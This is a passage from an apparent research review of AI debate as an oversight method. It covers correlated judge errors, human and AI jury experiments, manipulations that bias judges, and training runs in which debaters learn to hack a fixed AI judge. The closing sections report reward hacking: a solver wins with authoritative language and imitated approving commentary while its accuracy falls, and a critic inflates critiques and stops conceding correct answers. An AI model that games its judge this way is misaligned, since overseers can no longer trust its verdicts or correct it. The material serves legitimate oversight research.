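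The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority would have reached about 94% if the models had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

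On three other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the correct answers. But better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the missing accuracy, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their correlation to 0.46.

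*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote tended to reinforce their shared mistake.

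*SLMJury* reports a 0.06-point gain for its best three-model jury, which is smaller than the measurement's statistical uncertainty of about 0.12 points. The test was also easier than judging a debate, because each judge had a reference answer to compare with the solution. When the judges criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own, accuracy fell in every configuration.

Mixing models from different developers seems a natural way to reduce shared error, but the benefit is small so far. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may achieve little. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

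p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two judges each make a mistake 10% of the time. Reducing the correlation between their mistakes, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found a drop of that size in ρ when they paired models from different families instead of the same family and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The rate at which both models accepted false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, ρ also fell, but the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A judge chosen for being different can be less accurate, which cancels the gain.

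Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They present a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two judges each accept both statements, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses consistent mistakes. A panel that accepts "57 is prime" and rejects "57 is not prime" passes, so passing is only weak evidence that the judges share no misconceptions.

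Most of these experiments used models weaker than current ones, but stronger models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

Human panels probably hold more independent information. Kohli estimates that ten people count as four to six independent judges on the same tasks. That estimate assumes that the people are interchangeable. It also takes the majority view of 100 people as correct, so a misconception that most people share would count as the right answer.

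### An experiment with human juries

Carro and colleagues tested juries on debates, using 507 people and several AI models as judges. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, each defending one of two opposing statements. In the main conditions, people chose a statement and rated their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Each person judged a single session, so nobody could learn from an earlier debate.

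Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In this group, 20.7% switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4.4% switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The gain within the debate group is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and worse than guessing, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished nine points apart, a difference that could easily arise by chance in samples of this size.

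People who began with a false belief about the general topic improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, while those who began with a true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The first group was still wrong more often than right, so by Condorcet's jury theorem a larger jury of such people would do worse than one of them alone.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether debate corrects the underlying misconception. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the accuracy of people who answered the debated question. We would expect this if debate had changed the general belief, which would correct many related answers at once. But 58.4% was not reliably above chance, and the difference between the two groups is uncertain by more than 13 percentage points in either direction.

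#### Voting, confidence and discussion

To study voting, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members' votes, these figures rose to 45.8% and 65.3%.

These gains of almost 20 points come mostly from debate, since they compare votes before and after it. The effect of voting should be measured against individual verdicts after a debate, which were right 61.3% of the time in an overlapping pool of participants. By that measure, majority voting added about one point and confidence weighting about four. Across 72 groups, confidence weighting produced only two more correct verdicts than a simple majority, too few to show that it is better.

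The groups' starting beliefs mattered more than the voting rule. After the debate, a simple majority was right in 83.3% of groups where most members started with the true general belief and in 41.7% of groups where most started with the false one.

Discussion did not improve on the debate. After small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. When one person discussed the question with two AI models that took opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

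Dropping uncertain verdicts looked more promising. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74.0% of the time, and those with at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts in the pool. The stricter limit kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. Using this filter in training would discard most debates and reward debaters for making the judge feel certain. The consultancy results show that confidence can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy.

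The researchers assigned the debaters their positions and did not train them to exploit judges, which is an important limit on all these results. The debaters argued about a fixed set of 100 questions and didn't know beforehand what the judges believed. The experiment measures how juries perform on average against capable advocates, so juries could be far less accurate than these results suggest once debaters have been trained.

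### What happens when an AI jury shares a belief

The AI part of the same experiment shows shared error more clearly, because Carro and colleagues instructed each AI judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. They built panels of three and seven judges in which either the true or the false belief had a one-judge majority. This design fixes overall accuracy near 50%, so the informative results are the differences between panels.

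In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote after the debate was right 95.5% of the time when most judges held the true belief, and 12.1% of the time when most held the false one. With seven judges, the figures were 91.9% and 20.7%. Increasing the panel from three to seven judges did not reliably improve final accuracy under any procedure. Reading a debate also did not help single copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that held the false belief, whose accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

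AI judges were more confident in answers that fit the belief they had been given, whether or not those answers were true. When that belief was false, their correct answers tended to come with lower confidence, so discarding low-confidence answers would remove the correct ones first.

Discussion pushed judges toward the majority's answer. In three-judge panels of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed 53.8% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without a consensus rule, 25.8% of minority judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted one. Irving and colleagues hoped that lies are easier to refute than to tell, but this may not hold when judges of the same model discuss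 a question.

Mixed panels did better. Carro and colleagues combined five models and gave the judges different demographic descriptions. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas in uniform panels of the same size it went from 50.9% to 48.1%. Mixed panels of three improved from 59.5% to 63.1%, which could be chance. Because the models and the descriptions varied together, we can't tell which helped. The researchers didn't test mixed panels that voted without discussion, so we don't know how much diversity would improve a simple vote.

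According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve a bias that most jurors share, however large the jury is. The results from the uniform AI panels fit that prediction, but they are weak evidence about how often real juries share a bias, because the experimenters gave the panels their shared belief.

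### When a jury removes an error and when it entrenches one

A jury can correct a systematic error that asking the same judge again cannot. Suppose the judge who thinks 57 is prime sits with two colleagues who know that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. They will outvote her every time. But if they use the same faulty rule as she does, the jury will give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will make it look better supported.

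For the claim with 200 leaf questions, a single judge who was stably wrong on 1% of leaves had an 87% chance of getting at least one leaf wrong. Taking the majority of three such judges with unrelated errors would reduce that chance to about 6%. If a tenth of each judge's errors are shared by all judges, the chance with three judges is about 22%, and a larger jury can't reduce it below 18%. If half the errors are shared, even an unlimited jury leaves a 63% chance.

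How much extra jurors help depends mainly on how many of the disputed questions would mislead most potential jurors, whether people or models. On those questions, adding jurors from the same pool tends to make a wrong verdict more likely. A juror who knows a different method or has different evidence helps more than several who reason alike, unless that juror is much less accurate. Jurors should also vote before they talk, because discussion can remove the independence that makes extra votes useful.

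Asking a judge the same question repeatedly is worthwhile only when its answers vary or the repetition changes whatever causes the mistake. Some small AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment strongly favoured the argument they read first. Without being told what to believe, Google's Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. Asking it once more with the order reversed would expose this bias, even if a hundred repetitions in the same order had not.

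To estimate the value of a jury before paying for one, a designer can give candidate jurors the same debates on questions with known answers, record their verdicts separately, and count the questions on which most of them are wrong. The share of such questions matters more than the average correlation because it approximates the error rate of a very large jury from the same pool. The debates should come from trained debaters wherever possible.

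## Measure where human judges err predictably

Counting wrong verdicts on questions with known answers gives an error rate but doesn't explain the errors. A judge who is right in 60% of debates may be answering carelessly, may be seeing too little evidence to settle the question, or may favour whichever side writes more. Of these causes, debaters can exploit only the preference for length.

### Apply the same manipulation to both sides

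An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one irrelevant feature of a debate, such as how much jargon a side uses. Suppose 60% of judges pick the true side of an ordinary debate. The experimenter then adds jargon to the true side for one group of judges and to the false side for another.

Suppose support for the true side is about 60% when neither side uses jargon. If judges favor the side that uses jargon, that support might be 70% when the true side uses it and 50% when the false side does. If jargon only makes the debate harder to follow, support might fall to 55% in both versions. If judges ignore jargon, support stays near 60% in both.

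We estimate the bias as half the gap in support between the two versions. If support is 70% in one and 50% in the other, the bias is 10 percentage points. We halve the gap because moving the jargon takes help away from one side and gives it to the other. Random error makes this estimate less precise but doesn't push it in either direction. Difficulty affects both versions equally, so it cancels out.

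Average accuracy would not reveal this bias, because judges are right 60% of the time across the two versions, the same as without jargon. Averaging the bias measure over judges can also hide bias. If half of them trust jargon and the other half distrust it equally, the measured bias is zero, but a debater who knows which kind of judge she faces can still exploit that judge's bias.

### Four manipulations in detective debates

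Liu and colleagues used this design in the experiment behind the 8.6-point shift mentioned earlier. AI models debated who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions, in front of people who had not read the stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often blamed. Each side presented facts, argued its case and then gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones.

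The researchers tested four manipulations:

- **Anchoring:** the side keeps returning to the facts in its opening as the frame for everything that follows.
- **Verbosity:** the side uses more words and adds a further supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** the side relies on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim.
- **Jargon:** the side uses legal or technical language that adds no substance.

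Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, making 68 debates across all stories. The manipulated debates used each manipulation on one side or the other, with two versions for each side. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict.

When the first speaker used a manipulation, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. Half the gap is 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Accuracy was nearly the same in the plain debates (51.4%) and the manipulated ones (51.5%), so an experiment that measured only accuracy would have missed this effect.

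| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who identified that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32.4% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 23.7% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28.0% |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 34.7% |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, and the data do not show that any of them works better than the others. Each estimate rests on only 72 to 76 judges. A standard test would need about 265 judges per manipulation to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift, and about 2,200 to have the same chance of detecting a 3-point shift.

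#### How far the result generalises

The researchers screened the manipulated debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary jargon or wordiness may have a smaller effect. But debaters trained to win would also keep using manipulations that work, so the screened debates may be a reasonable guide to what a judge would face in training.

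A larger concern is that the opponent never answered the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's arguments and left the other side's turns unchanged. In a live debate, Bob could point out that Alice's technical terms add nothing. The experiment shows that judges are susceptible when nobody warns them, but it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain after a good reply.

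In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a manipulation. Compared with the plain debates, the manipulations therefore helped only the second speaker, but the main analysis assumes they help both sides. Only 72 people judged a plain debate, so this could be chance, and a repeat of the experiment should assign more judges to plain debates.

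The interval from 2.9 to 14.2 mainly reflects the limited number of judges. Four detective stories can't show how much the shift would vary across topics, and Liu and colleagues caution that scientific debates may differ.

#### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. If so, speaking first would help a side by about 11 points (half the gap), about as much as verbosity, the manipulation with the largest estimated effect.

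But each story kept the same speaking order in all its debates. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% on the others. Those other stories may have been harder for people, though they weren't for the six AI judges, who gave eight correct verdicts out of 12 on the plain debates for those stories and five out of 12 on the plain debates for the stories where the accuser spoke first. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

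#### Few judges spotted the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. In manipulated debates, 55.2% reported noticing bias, compared with 48.6% in plain debates, which contained no manipulation. Only 30% could say which side used the manipulation, and 11% could name its type.

Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a manipulation may help people resist it, but the questions came after the verdict, so judges may have been more willing to call a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the side were also no more accurate about the culprit.

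Judges' familiarity with a type of manipulation had no measurable effect on whether they went along with it. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Judges who based their verdicts on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for other judges who gave reasons. Part of this difference arises because judges cited physical evidence mostly in the two stories where accuracy was highest. Those who cited it also sided with the manipulated side in 31 of 45 debates (69%), slightly more often than average, so attending to better evidence may improve accuracy without removing the bias.

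### What the shift would do to a jury

A shift of 8.6 percentage points can reverse a majority. Suppose each judge has a 55% chance of picking the true side, and the false side's manipulation reduces this to 46.4%. The majority of 101 independent judges would then be right about 23% of the time, down from about 84%.

The majority's accuracy depends heavily on where the true shift lies within the interval. If the shift were 2.9 points, the lower end, the majority would still be right about 66% of the time. At the upper end, 14.2 points, it would be right about 3% of the time. On questions where judges start at 80%, a large jury would almost always be right even with the largest of these shifts. A designer therefore needs to know both the size of the bias and how close judges are to an even split on the disputed questions.

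If both sides use the manipulation equally well, the effects might cancel. An honest debater would then have to use empty jargon to keep up, and training would reward both sides for it.

### Deferring to the AI system

Judges can also be biased before a debate starts, for example by knowing which answer a generally reliable AI system prefers. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 106 UK freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from the constructed language Lojban.

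Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and were told that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. After revising their estimates, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final answers were right on 74% without the research guide and 73% with it, so they would have done about as well by always agreeing with GPT-4. The guide did not help overall, perhaps because many of its suggestions were unhelpful on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Experts judged only 39% of the suggestions on those questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

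When GPT-4 was wrong, its answer made participants more confident in the wrong option, and their own research raised that confidence further. In written explanations, several said they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as support. Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Participants still moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so the evidence had some effect on them.

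The experiment doesn't fully separate this bias from difficulty. Each question came with one fixed answer from GPT-4, and the questions it got wrong may also be ones where a web search misleads people. A cleaner test would give two groups the same question and show one group a correct answer and the other a wrong one, both attributed to GPT-4.

Deference to the model can also make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model did better than both the model and people working alone. Participants who answered factual questions correctly had shorter conversations (4.5 turns on average) than those who answered wrongly (5.6 turns). This is consistent with a strategy of answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. With a model that is right 95%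 of the time, this strategy gives high accuracy but catches almost none of the model's errors on questions the judge can't answer.

For this reason, Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing oversight methods with open consultancy, in which the AI system argues for the answer it thinks is right. Ordinary consultancy experiments make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it will be wrong half the time. The researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. But open consultancy works well only when the model is usually right and honest, and a developer checking for deception can't assume that it is.

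The results provide little direct evidence about full debates, because Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns. In a preliminary experiment, they showed people one AI-written argument for each answer. Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. The researchers caution that stronger methods or expert judges might avoid the bias. In a debate between two copies of the same model, a judge's trust in the model favours neither side unless she knows, or thinks she knows, which answer the model would give by itself.

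### When judges already hold strong beliefs

Debate may also correct some of the biases judges start with. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. They judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated the claim over three rounds, or one copy, acting as a consultant, argued for an assigned answer. Judges could ask questions in both cases.

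| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for judges with mainstream views, but the 4.7-point difference for sceptical judges could be due to chance.

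Much of the benefit came from protecting correct beliefs. Of the judges who started out right and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong answer, only 49.3% were still right at the end. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. An opponent seems to help most when the judge already has the right answer and someone is arguing against it.

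Debate also gave judges a more realistic sense of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

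These results are good evidence that debate can improve the verdicts of people with strong views, but weaker evidence that it removes their bias. The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so holding sceptical views barely affected how often people were right about these claims. The gain could have come from learning relevant facts rather than from a reduction in bias. To measure the bias, we would need to know whether each group tended to favour claims that suited its views, and whether debate weakened that tendency. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, false general beliefs did lower accuracy on specific questions. Debate helped the people who held those beliefs, but most of their answers were still wrong.

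Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges descriptions of people with different backgrounds and beliefs. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The researchers also tested AI judges on claims about climate change to see whether the findings extended beyond COVID-19. An AI judge that is more accurate than the people it imitates may be useful for supervision, but it's a poor measure of human error because it won't reproduce some of the mistakes people make.

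### Separate leniency from the ability to tell true from false

Some judges accept too many claims and others too few, whatever the evidence. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures this tendency separately from the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It suits leaf questions, where the judge accepts or rejects a single claim.

The calculation uses two rates. The hit rate H is the share of true claims the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false claims she accepts. A function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2. The two measures are then

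d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling true claims from false ones. The criterion c measures how much it takes to convince her, and is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one. The standard version of these measures assumes that a judge's impressions of true claims and of false claims follow normal curves of equal width.

| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
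|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2 | 0 |
| Lenient | 98% | 50% | 74% | 2 | −1 |
| Less discerning | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1 | 0 |

The lenient judge distinguishes true from false claims as well as the balanced one does, but she accepts half of all false claims. She needs a stricter threshold for accepting claims, while the less discerning judge needs better evidence or more knowledge. The two have similar accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would hide this difference. A dishonest debater could exploit the lenient judge much more easily whenever winning depends on getting a false claim accepted.

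The measures also work when a judge chooses between two sides, if we treat "the first speaker is right" as the claim. In the detective debates, judges accepted that claim 63% of the time when it was true and 59% of the time when it was false, which gives a d′ of about 0.1 and a c of about −0.3. On average, the judges could barely tell the culprit from the innocent suspect and leaned towards the first speaker, although differences between the stories may explain part of that lean.

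Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used signal detection to analyze 14 AI judges that assessed answers to questions about images. They varied only the explanation attached to each answer. Adding an ordinary, plausible explanation reduced the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%.

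The explanations made the judges more lenient, shifting the average c by −0.39, without clearly changing d′. Accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Generic text that didn't support the specific answer did not have this effect. Explanations written to be persuasive had no greater effect on average than plain ones, so a search for manipulative language would miss much of the problem. The size of the effect may not carry over to people judging debates, because Cai and colleagues tested AI judges without an opposing debater, and two of the 14 did not become worse at rejecting wrong answers.

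One proposal is to apply these measures to human judges during a debate. Before choosing a winner, judges would rate whether each sub-claim is true and how confident they are in that rating. An experimenter could then compute d′ for the sub-claims and meta-d′, which measures how well a judge's confidence separates her correct answers from her wrong ones. A judge whose meta-d′ is far below her d′ can often tell true claims from false ones, but her confidence is a poor guide to which of her answers are correct.

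Having judges rate each sub-claim would locate their errors more precisely than a single verdict at the end. It could show, for instance, that a judge evaluates technical sub-claims well but accepts nearly every claim about cost. However, someone must know the truth of every sub-claim, and ratings within one debate influence one another, so 20 sub-claims provide less information than 20 separate debates. Asking for a rating at each step may also make judges more careful than they would be in training.

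### What the early error tallies recorded

Earlier debate experiments mostly tested whether judges did better with two debaters than with one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about long stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, with one debater.

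Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of mistakes. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, after one round or immediately after changing her mind. In consultancies, 52% of errors came from the consultant hiding the relevant evidence. They expected better debaters to fix the problem of missed arguments but worsen the problem of hidden evidence.

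Stopping right after a change of mind looks like a habit that a debater could exploit by saving a surprising argument for the right moment. We can't tell from the tally whether it was a habit, because the tally sorts past mistakes and doesn't test whether the same judge would repeat them.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that human judges made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy, even when the researchers excluded low-confidence verdicts. The judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates. These comparisons of average performance are useful, but they do not identify which features of an argument lead a judge to choose the wrong side.

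### What these experiments can miss

A test can find only the biases its designers included. Liu and colleagues chose biases from published lists, kept those that appeared in at least two sources, and dropped any that were difficult to create through text alone, including confirmation bias. Screening with AI judges narrows the search further because it tends to discard manipulations that work only on people. A debater trained against human verdicts is not limited to listed biases and may find an effect that psychologists have never named.

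Debate experiments usually have one correct side and one incorrect side, so they can't show how judges err when both sides are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako ran debates in which two AI debaters each proposed a solution and both could be wrong. On one set of problems, with GPT-5 as both debaters, an AI judge gave the correct verdict in only 11% of cases where both were wrong, compared with 62% under consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right. Human judges may or may not make the same mistake.

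Rare errors are also hard to find. A judge who is consistently wrong on one leaf question in a thousand would probably pass a test of several hundred questions, but debaters could still steer arguments to a question she gets wrong.

Judge error is hardest to measure on questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the ones debate is meant for. All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could check. Part of the method still works without known answers. If judges of an open safety question change their verdict when the jargon moves from one side to the other, the jargon is influencing them.

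This works for irrelevant features such as length, jargon and speaking order, because an experimenter can move them from one side to the other without changing the facts. It doesn't work for false beliefs about the subject. A judge who thinks 57 is prime will say so regardless of which side speaks first or how plainly they write. We can identify her mistake by dividing 57 by 3, but on an open question we couldn't distinguish a consistent error like hers from knowledge.

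## Test whether training teaches debaters to exploit the judge

A bias that researchers measure in a study does harm only if debaters learn to exploit it during training. To learn this, they must sometimes produce arguments that trigger the bias, and those arguments must get more reward than honest ones. A debater that never writes jargon can't learn that the judge rewards it, and a bias that adds only a few points may matter less than the reward for being right.

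The direct test is to train debaters and compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers throughout training. The main such experiments use AI models as judges, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The researchers hide those answers from the judge and use them only to count its mistakes.

### A fixed judge and three kinds of reward

Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. Alone, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers wanted the model to surpass its judge because they expect developers to use one generation of models to judge the next.

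They compared three training conditions:

- **Single-player:** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- **Debate:** Bob reads Alice's solution and criticises it before the judge decides.
- **Ground truth:** a program compares Alice's answer with the correct one, and there is no judge. This shows roughly how far training could get with accurate rewards.

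In the debate condition, one model plays both Alice and Bob under different instructions. Each can reason privately before writing, and the judge sees only what they choose to show.

The judge votes eight times on each solution, and Alice and Bob each receive a reward equal to the share of votes they win. All eight votes come from the same model, so averaging them doesn't remove the errors that model makes consistently.

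### How a falling correlation reveals judge hacking

Alice's reward rises whether she becomes more accurate or merely more persuasive. To tell these apart, Brown-Cohen and Kenton tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

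Suppose Alice answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| Stage | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Alice has learned to fool the judge | 69 | 28 | 71% | 0.14 |
| Bob has learned to fool the judge | 14 | 1 | 43% | 0.21 |

When Alice fools the judge, her win rate rises from 70% to 97%, although she is right no more often than before. The judge's accuracy still looks tolerable because most of her answers are correct. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows that the judge can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and it falls whichever debater fools the judge.

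Brown-Cohen and Kenton use a falling MCC as their working definition of reward hacking. The MCC can also fall without hacking, for instance because Alice's remaining mistakes are harder to spot or because she makes very few. If the judge in the first row kept the same error rates while Alice improved to 95% correct, the MCC would drop to 0.30. But if she improved from 65% to 75% correct, close to the range in this experiment up to the peak, it would only drop from 0.53 to 0.51. A large fall over that range, together with rising reward and falling accuracy, is good evidence of hacking.

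### What happened with and without an opponent

All three signs appeared in the single-player runs. Alice's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined while her reward kept growing, and the MCC fell steadily. She relied increasingly on authoritative language, unjustified shortcuts and commentary that imitated someone else's favourable assessment. About 90% of her solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights had not changed, so this came from Alice's solutions.

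With Bob in the game, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Debate peaked at 74.7% on held-out problems, slightly above single-player training (72.6%) but below ground truth (77.3%).

Brown-Cohen and Kenton summarise this as recovering about 45% of the performance gap. The figure is debate's gain over single-player training divided by the gain from using ground truth:

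(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This is a ratio of two small differences, and the ground-truth peak comes from only one run. If the true ground-truth peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. The researchers pooled three single-player runs and four debate runs, and calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher. They warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

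The stability after the peak has more practical value than the two extra points, because a developer working on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks and stop there. But part of the stability may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A single-player run slowed to match would show how much of the benefit is due to Bob.

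### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The judge favoured length, as people did in the detective debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their account of the project that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

A dominant critic harms Alice's training because she learns from differences in reward. If her right solutions earn 0.9 on average and her wrong ones 0.3, training pushes her towards right ones. But if Bob can get both kinds rejected, both earn close to 0 and she learns little.

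The researchers tried limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew as players went further over the limit. The limits did not apply to Alice's solutions or anyone's private reasoning. Peak accuracy was similar at all three settings. At 150 words, Bob wrote more aggressively and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. Brown-Cohen and Kenton conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

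Some errors in a long proof take more than 100 words to explain, so if Bob reaches the limit first, the judge may reward a wrong solution. The limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. Even with limits, Bob used bold type and capitals, and quibbled over ambiguous wording in the problems. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, and when the votes are averaged, two still give him 0.25.

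Telling Bob to be honest did not help. When instructed to confirm correct solutions, he often did so early in training. By the end he rarely conceded and behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack, because agreeing with Alice reduces his reward. Training can also override harmful instructions. When the researchers instructed Alice to give convincing wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak. They call this a fairly mild test, since a model with misaligned goals from earlier training may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

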